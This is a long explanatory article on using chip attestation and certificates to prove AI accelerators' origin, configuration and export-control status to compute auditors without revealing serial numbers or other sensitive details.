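# Proving the Origin and Configuration of AI Chips to Compute Auditors Without Full Disclosure

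## What chip attestation is, and the audit problem it is meant to solve

Chip attestation lets a computer chip produce a signed statement about itself that someone can check remotely. The chip uses a secret key to sign a short report listing its model, some of its settings, and the firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) it loaded at start-up. Anyone with the maker's public key can check whether the report came from one of that maker's real chips and whether it was altered on the way. Laptops and servers have long used this technique. The newer idea is to use it on AI accelerators, which are chips built for training and running AI models, such as data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. The results would go to a compute auditor, a person or body that checks an operator's claims about its AI chips for a regulator, a treaty body or a contract partner.

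An auditor may care about a chip's provenance (who designed, made, packaged and sold it, and to whom) and its configuration (its current firmware, settings, memory and links to other chips). Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024), a guide from the industry body that writes many of the specifications in this area, makes a similar distinction. Makers and others in the supply chain can certify static facts once, but the device must provide fresh evidence of facts that may change during its life.

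In a hypothetical audit, an operator declares 20,000 accelerators at two sites. The auditor must verify that each one is genuine, belongs to a permitted class of chip, runs approved firmware, and has been counted once. The operator is willing to prove all of this, but will not hand over serial numbers, the split of the chips among its customers, or the exact firmware build on each machine. It may have legitimate reasons to withhold these details. Anyone with a list of serial numbers could track the hardware from owner to owner, the split is a commercial secret that belongs partly to the customers, and a list of firmware builds would show an attacker which machines still have a known flaw.

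The case is invented, but its scale is realistic. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) mentions an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip machine, the paper puts the supercomputer's power draw at more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

### Why governments watch compute

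That power bill is part of the reason governments take an interest in computing power, or compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the data and algorithms that also go into an AI model. It is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips in a building that may cover several football fields. It is excludable, because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. It is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, which also makes compute easier to govern.

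The same paper acknowledges that an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that training spread over many sites would leave less to see. It also notes that most large data centres do ordinary computing, so finding the building does not show what is in it.

Verification of compute has barely begun, although Sastry and colleagues also describe compute as easy to measure, report and verify. They may be right about measuring and reporting. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 made companies report their large computing clusters, until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Ansari (2026) reviewed all three in *Hardware-Level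 Governance of AI Compute* and found "a reliance on self-reported compute figures" in each, with no independent technical means of checking them.

The seller has since begun some checking itself. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported at the end of November 2026 that Nvidia would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their GPUs are. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and will let Nvidia confirm their identity and location during US government inspections. This goes beyond self-reporting, but it doesn't help an operator that wants to keep those identities private.

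### What the chip is, where it is and what it is computing

A regulator who doubts a declaration of 20,000 accelerators might question what the chips are, where they are, or what they are being used for. These questions require different tools. Attestation of a chip's identity and configuration establishes only what the chip is, which helps verify its location insofar as a location proof depends on identifying the chip that responds.

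*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats locating chips and checking their use as separate goals. It describes two ways to locate chips. In the low-tech method, inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras. In the high-tech method, the chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. The timing method relies on a secret key to identify the chip, so if somebody extracts the key, a machine elsewhere can impersonate the chip. This dependence on the key matters in practice because *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's CSET, presents location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls.

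Auditors need other equipment to find out what the chips compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes devices, vetted by both sides, that log a random sample of the traffic inside a cluster, and sensors that record the chips' power draw. An analyst then compares the logs with the workloads the operator declared. Signed evidence can also cover workloads. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a version in which a model runs inside a hardware-isolated part of the machine, and an outsider can confirm that this model produced a given output. The cryptography is the same as for attesting chips, but it is applied to the software the customer runs.

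Compute accounting shows why the identity question still comes first. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this scheme, in which a developer produces a verifiable receipt for every workload it has run. If none of the receipts is for a forbidden training run, and together they account for the full capacity of its data centres, the developer had no capacity left for one. The argument fails if the capacity figure is wrong. If the operator in the example declared 20,000 accelerators but owned 22,000, its accounts could balance while the other 2,000 ran undeclared workloads. Attestation would not expose those 2,000 either, because a chip sends evidence only when challenged. Finding them takes sales records, inspections, or the custody checks that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests, which follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

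### Hashes, signatures, certificates and the root of trust

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and there is no practical way to build a second file with the same hash. An accelerator that supports attestation hashes its firmware at start-up and stores the result, called a measurement. The auditor can then compare the measurement with a reference value, the hash that the approved firmware should give.

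Imamura's *Attestable Audit* (2026) points out that when the code is proprietary, a match confirms only that something with the right hash is running. The checker has to trust whoever supplied the reference value about what that code does and whether it has a back door. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) similarly notes that a hash becomes meaningful once somebody ties it to something real, such as an audit of the code. So "approved firmware" in the example can only mean firmware approved by a body the auditor trusts.

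A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key, which stays secret, makes signatures, and anyone can use the public key to check them. An impostor can copy a serial number from ordinary memory into another device, but cannot copy a private key that never leaves the chip. An auditor can therefore check a chip's cryptographic identity by asking it to sign a newly generated message, because only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature.

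A public key alone does not show who made the chip. The maker therefore issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to that device. A higher key certifies the key that signed the certificate, and so on, forming a certificate chain up to a top key whose public half the checker has stored in advance. The checker verifies each signature from the chip's key up to the stored key and confirms that nobody has withdrawn any of the certificates.

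Measurements form a chain too. In a typical start-up, code in read-only memory hashes the next program before running it, that program hashes the one after, and each result goes into storage that later programs cannot rewrite. Nothing measures the first piece of code. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls such a part a "root of trust". It produces no evidence about itself, so somebody has to vouch for it. If the root is faulty, every later measurement is suspect. A server may hold several roots of trust, since its disk controllers and graphics accelerators can each have their own. A clean report on the main processor may therefore not show what the eight accelerators beside it are running.

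### Who does what

Birkholz and colleagues wrote their document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most of the internet's technical standards, which published it as RFC 9334 in January 2023. It defines roles and the messages that pass between them, and leaves the exact formats to others. Fitted to the example, the main roles look like this:

| Role | What it supplies | Who might fill it |
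|---|---|---|
| Attester | Evidence: signed claims about itself | Each accelerator |
| Endorser | Endorsements, such as a certificate for the attester's key | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | The hashes that approved firmware should give | The chip maker, or a body that reviews firmware |
| Verifier | An attestation result, after checking the evidence | A body that auditor and operator both accept |
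| Relying party | A decision based on the result | The compute auditor |

The verifier also needs a policy, which is the set of rules for judging evidence. Whoever controls the verifier writes this policy, and in the example it would include the list of permitted chip classes. The auditor has its own policy for using the results, which would cover matters such as how many failures among 20,000 it will accept.

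One organisation may fill several roles. This is convenient on an office network, but it can defeat the purpose of an audit. If the operator ran the verifier, the auditor would again be relying on the operator's own figures, now signed. If the chip maker issued the certificates, supplied the reference values and ran the verifier, the auditor would have to trust that one company for everything.

### One challenge and one response

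Suppose the auditor picks one accelerator to test. The auditor asks the verifier for a nonce, an unpredictable number made for this one exchange. The verifier generates the nonce, records the time, and sends the nonce to the auditor, who passes it to the accelerator over the operator's network. The accelerator combines the nonce with its claims, including the measurements from start-up, and signs them together with its private key.

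This evidence goes back to the auditor, who forwards it unopened to the verifier. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to the maker's stored key and checks the signature on the evidence. It confirms that the nonce is the one it issued, compares the measurements with the reference values, and applies its policy. It then signs a result and sends it to the auditor. The result may be only a pass or fail, or it may include details such as the class of chip. If the auditor accepts the result, one of the 20,000 accelerators has passed.

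The nonce is there to stop replay. Without it the operator could record a good response on Monday, sell the accelerator on Tuesday, and submit the recording at every audit from then on. A recorded response contains an old nonce, so the verifier rejects it. The verifier can also set a time limit, using only its own clock:

time of checking − time of sending the nonce < limit

This shows that the accelerator signed recently. It does not show that the accelerator measured its firmware recently. If the machine started up forty days ago, the measurement is forty days old, however fresh the signature. Birkholz and colleagues offer a stricter test, in which the device also reports how old the measured value was when it signed:

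(time of checking − time of sending the nonce) + reported age of the value < limit

With a limit of one day, a response that takes two seconds passes the simple test but fails the stricter one. The device reports the age, so the verifier has to decide whether to believe it. Even then, the firmware could change a moment after the signature.

### What the exchange gives away

The operator's concern is how much this exchange discloses. A standard device certificate usually contains the model name, serial number and public key. The evidence contains firmware hashes, which anyone with a list of known hashes can match to exact builds. Birkholz and colleagues warn that evidence can reveal a great deal about a device's internal state, and that knowing which firmware is weak helps an attacker choose targets.

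Sending the evidence by another route helps a little. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the device sends its evidence straight to the verifier and receives a signed result, which it can then show to others as a traveller shows a passport. The auditor in the example would see only the result, but the verifier would still see all the evidence. Over a whole audit, the verifier would assemble the list of serial numbers that the operator wanted to keep private.

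A valid certificate also does not show that the chip belongs to the operator. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to allow only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same maker. An auditor has the same problem, because an operator could use a genuine accelerator in another company's building to pass the check for a chip it never bought.

Direct anonymous attestation, a cryptographic method, could restore secrecy by removing the chip's identity from the evidence. It lets a device prove that it belongs to a large set without revealing which member it is, so the operator's serial numbers would stay private. But it could also make the chip count unreliable, because the auditor needs to detect when two responses come from the same chip. If the method removes that ability entirely, 10,000 accelerators could each respond twice and be counted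 as 20,000.

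## Deciding which facts about a chip the auditor needs

Whether the operator can keep its serial numbers private depends first on what the auditor asks for and second on cryptography. The auditor should start from the rule it enforces and work out the smallest set of facts that would show whether the operator complies.

A US export rule of November 2026 makes a useful exercise. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, set it out in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that rent out a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or certain other countries. The law firm analysis Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million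 units of Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure of peak speed, added up over the chips that serve those companies. To check a data centre against that limit, an auditor would need to establish that:

- each accelerator has a certain TPP;
- a certain number of accelerators serve companies from the restricted countries;
- the parent companies of all other customers are somewhere else;
- the operator's sites do, or do not, count as one data centre;
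- the total is no more than 12 million.

Attestation helps an auditor verify each accelerator's total processing performance (TPP), because the chip can prove its identity and the maker can certify what a chip with that identity is capable of. The facts about customers come from the operator's own files, so much of this audit would still depend on paperwork, however good the chip's cryptography is. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and must treat a refusal to supply enough information as a warning sign.

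An audit can also work perfectly but enforce a useless rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that proving a developer stayed under a limit on training operations does not show that the limit was low enough to address the danger.

### Who is in a position to know

An accelerator can measure some facts about itself, such as the hash of its firmware and whether it is in confidential-computing mode, in which the hardware shields a customer's data from the machine's owner. It cannot determine which factory packaged it. It could store and sign a factory's name, but it could not verify the name that somebody had entered.

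The auditor also depends partly on the maker to establish a chip's speed. Makers often disable part of a chip before selling it, because of a defect or to create a slower product, so two chips of the same design can differ widely in speed. The chip may be able to report which units are enabled, but the maker has to vouch for how fast the chip can run with those units and whether anyone could re-enable the others. Sellers know who first bought the chip, but only the operator and its customers know who is using it now.

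US export law already limits who can vouch for a chip. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2025), a factory that wants to export an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip is over the control limit. A government-approved designer can overcome the presumption by attesting to the chip's performance. The factory or an approved packaging company can also overcome it by attesting that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. An end user's attestation is not enough. The November 2026 rule narrows these options for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are located.

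The transistor test shows how little a checker may need to see. The factory can multiply the area of the die, the piece of silicon inside the package, by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. For a die of 100 square millimetres and a process that fits 200 million transistors into each, the result is 20 billion. The true number may be much lower, but the chip is clearly under the limit of 30 billion. The factory needs to analyse the confidential design file only when a chip comes close to that limit.

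Facts also differ in how long they stay true. If one certificate covered both a chip's key and its owner, every resale would make it wrong. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile*, which covers certificates for whole machines, therefore provides a separate kind of certificate for attributes whose lifecycle differs from the key's.

The table below applies these distinctions to the operator with 20,000 accelerators. The last column gives the narrowest answer that would still let an auditor apply a typical rule.

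| Claim | Who can vouch for it | When it can change | What the full fact gives away | Would yes or no suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | Maker, by certifying its key | Never, unless someone steals the key | Maker, and often the serial number | Yes: "from an accepted maker" |
| Its TPP is below a limit | Maker; a laboratory can test samples | At manufacture; later if someone can unlock units | The model, or close to it | Yes |
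| Its memory bandwidth is below a limit | Maker; a laboratory can test samples | Usually only at manufacture | Together with TPP, usually the model | Yes |
| An accepted company packaged it | The packaging company | Never | The maker's supplier | Yes |
| Its firmware is approved | Chip, for the hash; a reviewer, for the approval | At any update | The exact build and its known flaws | Yes |
| Its security mode is on | Chip | When the operator changes the setting | How the operator runs its machines | Yes |
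| Its links to other chips are below a limit | Maker, for capacity; chip, for links now active | When the operator reconfigures the server | The type of server | Yes |
| No cluster exceeds a set size | Operator or installer; an inspector can check | Whenever someone moves a cable | The layout of the data centre | Yes, if the rule defines a cluster |
| Its first buyer was eligible | Seller | Never | The seller's customer list | Yes |
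| The operator owns or leases it | Operator, with sale or lease records | At any sale or new lease | Finances and suppliers | Yes |
| Restricted customers use less than a set total | Operator, from customer records | Daily | Customers and their shares | Yes, for the total |

NVIDIA's *Validated Configuration Profile Template* is a comparable list for engineers who document servers that do confidential computing. For each field, it lists who is responsible for the evidence: NVIDIA and the server's manufacturer or integrator for the GPU's model, number, firmware, mode and topology, and the platform operator and security team for the network. The form also has fields for the operating system's kernel, the BIOS version and the driver. Someone rebuilding the server needs all of this, but an auditor who copied the form would collect far more than most rules require.

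### Total Processing Performance, worked through

Speed is the property that US regulators have defined most exactly. For each processing unit on a chip, the formula in the current control is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's TPP is the sum over all its units. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. Data sheets usually list the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so their figures may already include the factor of 2 in the TPP formula. Bit length is the number of bits in the larger of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts.

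The main limit is 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's data-sheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of those operations. A chip reaches it with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 SXM, the version used in large servers, lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique for skipping multiplications by zero. The control counts only dense arithmetic, without such skipping, which halves the figure to 1,979 trillion. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, is rated at 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second.

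H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

Both chips run half as fast at 16 bits, which cancels out the doubled bit length and leaves their TPP unchanged. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times the limit, and the H20's is just under half of it. The H100 result also fits a TechCrunch estimate, repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each.

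A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 but under 4,800 can still fall into the same control category if its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the advanced logic dies in square millimetres. Nvidia lists the H100's die at 814 square millimetres, and the H20 reportedly uses the same die.

| | H100 | H20 | Control limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 4,800 |
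| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 5.92, if TPP is at least 1,600 |

The H20 also falls outside a lower tier of the control, which starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at a TPP of 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. It comes so close to meeting each pair of criteria that this is unlikely to be an accident.

TPP is by definition an asserted fact, because it is a theoretical peak that regulators take from the highest speed the manufacturer advertises. A test can refute a claim that a chip is below the 4,800 limit, for example if the chip reaches 5,000. It can't confirm the claim, because a chip that reaches only 3,000 may be running below its peak. Laboratory tests are still useful. For certain exports to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent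 US laboratory to confirm the speed, memory and interconnect figures in the licence application. The laboratory may pick a representative sample from each batch. An auditor could rely on such a test for the model and then use attestation to tie each of the 20,000 accelerators to that model.

### What "below the threshold" still gives away

If the maker certifies that a chip is below 4,800 in TPP and below 5.92 in performance density, an auditor who enforces only those limits doesn't need the model name. The H20 would pass, and so would an older or smaller chip from another maker.

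The answer still rules out the H100 and everything faster. In a large, recently built AI data centre, that may leave few candidates, and an observer could reasonably guess that the chip is an H20. A "no" would reveal less there, because most leading accelerators are over the limit.

Several answers together can reveal a value the operator wants to keep secret. If the auditor could choose a new limit each time, it could find any whole-number TPP up to 21,000 with only 15 yes-or-no questions, because each question halves the range and 2<sup>15</sup> is 32,768. The auditor and operator should therefore agree on a few limits before the audit starts.

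A single question can also be so narrow that a "yes" nearly identifies the chip model. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes a US tariff on chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth within a set range. The H100 and its successor, the H200, have the same TPP, but the H200 has faster memory, so a bandwidth range can help distinguish them.

Totals can also reveal which chips an operator has. If the operator reported that its 20,000 accelerators had a combined TPP of 316,640,000, anyone could divide to get 15,832 per chip and conclude that they were probably all H100s or H200s. The operator can avoid this by reporting only that the total is below an agreed ceiling, provided the ceiling isn't too close to the true total.

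### Links between chips

Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange results, so slow links between them leave them waiting much of the time. The operator's 20,000 accelerators could train a very large model on a fast network, but in isolated servers they would be better suited to running already-trained models.

TPP does not measure link speed. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, but the same 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. The first US control, in October 2022, applied only to chips with link speeds of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then sold the A800, a version of its A100 chip with link speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second. A year after the first control, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) announced simpler replacement criteria that left out link speed. The January 2026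 rule on exports to China requires exporters to declare link speed and laboratories to confirm it, but sets no limit.

That rule defines interconnect bandwidth as the total transfer rate in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, excluding connections to other chips in the same package. An H100's total is 1,028 gigabytes per second, with 900 over NVLink and 128 over the ordinary connection to the rest of the server.

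The maker can vouch for this figure, but the figure describes only what the chip could do. The chip can report which of its links are active. Beyond the server, data passes through network cards, switches and cables, and the chip cannot detect how they are connected. The auditor has to get the layout from the operator or the installer, or send an inspector to trace the cables.

Some records of these links already exist. Ansari notes that cloud companies hold data on the network topology of their GPUs and rates monitoring based on this data as deployable today, although each company's records cover only its own machines. The H100 also has counters for traffic over NVLink and its server connection. Engineers designed them for debugging and can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them weak against an operator who wants to cheat. They also count only past traffic, so a low reading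 does not rule out a later training run.

An auditor could instead test a claim such as "no more than 1,000 of these accelerators share a network faster than 100 gigabits per second", which the operator could prove without publishing its floor plan. Comparing network and chip speeds requires converting units, because networks are usually rated in bits and chips in bytes. A hundred gigabits per second is 12.5 gigabytes per second, or about 1% of what a single H100 can move, so the auditor cannot verify a claim about the network from the speed of the chip's own ports.

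### Names and vague words

The most common mistake is to ask for an identifier when a property would be enough. Serial numbers are tempting because an auditor can use them to look up almost anything later, including things it has no reason to know under the rule.

Sometimes the law requires only that a company be on a list. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that, since November 2026, factories and packaging companies have needed a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. An auditor checking this needs to know that the designer qualifies, but not who it is. The list of approved designers from January 2025 has 33 names, including Boeing and Sony. Far fewer of them sell data-centre accelerators, so an auditor who learns that the designer is on the list can rule out most of the names, but still can't tell which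 of the rest it is.

An auditor can even search for particular chips without seeing the operator's serial numbers. If police are looking for 300 stolen accelerators, the auditor can give the operator a list of their serial numbers and ask it to prove that none of its chips is on the list. Counting the operator's chips is harder, but the auditor does not need their serial numbers for that either.

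An auditor can also make the opposite mistake of accepting a property too vague to test. "Secure" and "for civilian use" are examples, but numbers can be vague too. The revoked US order on AI made cloud companies report clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second, but it did not specify the bit length of the operations. A cluster of 60,000 H100s performs about 0.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> dense operations per second at 16 bits and 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> at 8 bits, so whether it exceeds the speed threshold depends on which bit length is used. TPP avoids this problem by multiplying speed by bit length.

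The November 2026 rule has a similar gap. Its limit of 12 million TPP applies to one data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose the operator uses 500 H100s at each of its two sites to serve Chinese companies. Each site supplies 7.9 million TPP, under the limit, but together they supply 15.8 million. If the sites only exchange backups at night, the auditor could know the model, location and customer of every chip and still not know whether the operator needs a licence. If the rule set a minimum bandwidth between sites, or banned running one job across both, the auditor could check for that.

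## Issuing a certificate of origin and binding it to the chip

The factory, the packaging company, the seller and perhaps a customs office each need a way to sign a fact and attach it to one particular chip. The attribute certificate, a standard format that long predates interest in auditing AI chips, lets them do this. *An Internet Attribute Certificate Profile for Authorization* (Farrell, Housley and Turner, 2010) describes it as a signed identity and set of attributes.

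### Facts in one certificate, the key in another

An attribute certificate contains a pointer to its holder, some facts about the holder, and the issuer's signature. Unlike the key certificate that the maker issues for a chip, it contains no key. Farrell and colleagues compare the key certificate to a passport and the attribute certificate to an entry visa, which usually comes from a different authority and expires sooner.

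The table shows the main fields, filled in for an invented certificate in which a country's chip inspectorate approves one accelerator for import.

| Field | Purpose | Import approval |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Format of the certificate | 2 |
| Holder | Points to the chip | Key certificate number 48,113 from the maker |
| Issuer | Names the signer | The chip inspectorate |
| Serial number | Tells this certificate apart from the issuer's others | 907 |
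| Validity period | Start and end, to the second | All of 2027 |
| Attributes | The facts, at least one | Approved for import; permitted class B |
| Extensions | Information about the certificate, not the chip | Address of the list of withdrawn approvals |
| Signature | Shows who issued it and that nobody has changed it | The inspectorate's signature |

An import approval or a record of the chip's owner may go out of date long before the key does, which is one reason to keep both out of the key certificate. The maker is also the wrong source for many facts. To include an import approval, for example, it would have to ask the inspectorate about every chip before signing.

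The issuer can identify the holder by:

- the issuer and serial number of the holder's key certificate;
- the name in that key certificate;
- a hash of the holder's public key, or of its whole key certificate.

Farrell and colleagues recommend identifying the holder by the issuer and serial number of its key certificate when it uses that certificate to prove its identity, as an accelerator does. But if the maker reissues the key certificate under a new number, every approval that points to the old number will no longer match. A hash of the public key would still match because the key is the same, but a hash of the whole certificate would not, and software doesn't have to support hashes. Names are riskier because two holders can end up with the same one. An issuer should use only one method, since the underlying standard doesn't make clear which takes precedence if they conflict.

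A copied attribute certificate is of little use to a thief, because the auditor follows its pointer to the key certificate and challenges the chip to prove that it holds the matching private key.

### Adding an import approval without the maker

Suppose the operator brings some of its 20,000 accelerators into a country that requires approval. The importer gives the inspectorate the chips' key certificates. The inspectorate challenges all or a sample of the chips, checks the paperwork, and signs an attribute certificate for each chip. The maker doesn't have to reissue anything or even know about the approval. If the inspectorate later withdraws an approval, the key certificate remains valid and the chip can still prove that it is genuine.

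The auditor must then check two chains, one from the chip's key certificate up to the maker's top key, and the other from the approval up to a key that the auditor accepts for the inspectorate. Under the rules in Farrell and colleagues, the auditor must trust the inspectorate directly, for instance by listing it beforehand, even if it already trusts the maker. A higher authority can also restrict the kinds of fact an issuer may certify, so an auditor could accept the inspectorate's import approvals but reject its figures for a chip's speed.

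The inspectorate also has to decide how to withdraw approvals. If they last only a few hours, it can let them expire. But if an approval lasts a year and the inspectorate learns in March that the importer lied, auditors would go on accepting it until it expired in December. A long-lived approval should therefore include the address of a list of withdrawn approvals, which the auditor checks each time.

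An authority that issues attribute certificates must not also issue key certificates. Otherwise, somebody could mistake the revocation of one kind of certificate for the revocation of the other kind with the same serial number. A maker that wants to certify both its chips' keys and their speed therefore needs two separate signing authorities.

### The platform certificate, step by step

The Trusted Computing Group's platform certificate applies the same idea to a whole machine. Its issuer can use the attribute format or put the facts in a key certificate. The group published the current version, 2.1, in January 2026.

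The issuer starts by listing the machine's components in a hardware bill of materials. An entry can include a part's manufacturer, model, serial number and network addresses. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a framework for these lists in September 2023, and platform certificates already support many of the framework's fields, according to *Supply Chain Assurance Using TCG Technology* (Schiffman and Wiseman, 2024).

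The issuer also records how it collected the details of each part, for example from the firmware's inventory or over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on cards. A part's description can differ between these sources, so the checker needs to use the same source as the issuer. In version 2.1, as nsacyber's *v2.1 Overview* shows, each component has its own set of traits, and properties of the whole machine go in a separate, optional list.

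Next, the issuer ties the list to the machine's root of trust. In most PCs and servers this is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own key. The TPM's manufacturer signs a certificate for that key. The computer's manufacturer installs the TPM and issues a platform certificate whose holder field points to the TPM's certificate. On one HP test laptop, HP issued the platform certificate, and the holder field pointed to a certificate from Infineon, which made the TPM. A checker verifies both companies' signatures, challenges the TPM, and compares the list with the parts the machine reports.

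A reseller or integrator that later adds a network card can issue a delta certificate, which lists only the change and refers to the original certificate. A series of delta certificates can document the chain of custody. In an example from the Trusted Computing Group, one company builds and certifies the motherboard, a second assembles the computer, and a reseller adds cards and software. Each company adds its own statements.

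Anyone can issue a platform certificate, so the checker needs a policy on which signers to trust for which claims. The checker can verify the signature mathematically and a serial number by querying the device. For other claims, such as that the machine has passed a government security evaluation or that an accepted company packaged the chip, the checker has only the signer's word.

The component list is a weak way to identify an accelerator. The server's TPM signs with its own key, so its signature doesn't prove that the accelerator is real. The checking software reads the serial number from the accelerator itself, and a doctored accelerator could return a copied one. The server maker could fix this by adding a hash of the accelerator's own key certificate to the accelerator's entry in the list, since version 2.1 lets issuers extend the details for each part. The auditor would then challenge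 the accelerator as well as the TPM.

### What the NIST pilot built and found

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried platform certificates on real machines. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown et al., 2022) describes a prototype that covered laptops from Dell, HP and Lenovo, then servers from Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Intel, with Seagate hard drives in the Intel server. The equipment list included no accelerators.

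At first the team made its own certificates for the Dell and HP laptops, as a customer might. Later the two companies supplied laptops with certificates from the factory. To check a new laptop, an administrator booted it over the network into a temporary copy of Linux. A program then identified the laptop's parts, compared them with the certificate, and verified the signatures. Other software repeated the comparison while the laptop was in use and raised an alert if something had changed.

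The checks worked in the cases the team tried. An Intel machine failed them when the team gave it another machine's list of parts or the wrong platform certificate. The monitoring software also detected a change the team made to the hardware of a virtual machine (a simulated computer).

These swaps were simulated, and Boyens and colleagues make clear that nobody attacked the system the way a determined opponent would. The results show that the software can detect a substitute part that reports its own identity, but not that it can detect one programmed to report the original's serial number. Some of the software was also proof-of-concept code that its developers did not intend for production.

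The Seagate drives are the best guide to how accelerators might work, because each drive had its own key. The server's software sent the drive a challenge and checked the signed reply against Seagate's certificates. It then sent a random 16-byte number, and the drive returned a signed message with hashes of its firmware. The team compared the hashes with reference values it had received for the project. An ordinary customer would need the manufacturer to publish those values.

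Boyens and colleagues expected newer standards to extend this kind of check to other components. They named DICE, which gives small devices a root of trust, and SPDM, a protocol for communicating securely with parts inside a machine.

### Whether accelerators have such certificates

The established issuers of platform certificates make PCs and servers. Schiffman and Wiseman give Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Intel as examples. Intel also makes accelerators, but its entry concerns whole machines. An auditor therefore should not assume that an accelerator comes with its own platform certificate. However, the list dates from January 2024 and was not meant to be complete, so an accelerator maker may have a newer or private scheme.

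Accelerators can still be listed as components on a server's certificate, which could already help an auditor check the operator's servers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, for example, has a free checking tool that an inspector can run from a disk image on a machine with no network connection. But the result would show only that the server reports the same accelerators it had when it left the factory.

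Nvidia signs a key certificate for each of its recent data-centre GPUs, which helps prove that the GPU is genuine. Recording who packaged the GPU, who first bought it or which board it belongs to would need further certificates.

### One chip from wafer to data centre

The table lists the steps in an accelerator's production and sale, and who could sign at each one. This is a possible scheme built from existing formats, not a description of what any maker does.

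| Step | Who holds the signing key | What the signer can truthfully certify | What the signer cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | The foundry, which makes the silicon | The factory, process and die area; which dies passed | Final speed and memory |
| Packaging and final test | The packaging company, for assembly; the chip maker, for key and speed | Which dies and memory are in the package; which units work; that the key belongs to this chip | Which board the chip will go on |
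| Board assembly | The board maker | That this chip is on this board | Which server the board will go in |
| Server assembly | The server maker | The full list of parts | What happens after shipping |
| Resale | The reseller | What it changed, and who bought the server | What the buyer does with it |
| Import | The inspectorate | That it approved the chip | Whether the chip stays in the country |
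| Data centre | The operator, installer or repair company | Where the server went, and later repairs | Anything before delivery, except from others' records |

No party in the table can honestly certify everything about a chip. A foundry that certified the finished chip's memory would be guessing, because the memory is added to the package later. For the same reason, a server maker should cite the packaging company's certificate for the package's origin instead of certifying it itself.

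The chip maker can choose when to install the key. Wafer test is the earliest practical moment, since test equipment powers up each die and identifies the ones that work. Waiting until the final test avoids issuing certificates for dies that fail during packaging, but until then no one can cryptographically distinguish a genuine chip from a substitute.

### Installing the key

OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes how a public design for a root-of-trust chip does this. A similar block could sit inside an accelerator. The chip's maker, or "silicon creator", gives each chip secret values in a secure facility, and the chip uses them to derive a key pair called the creator identity.

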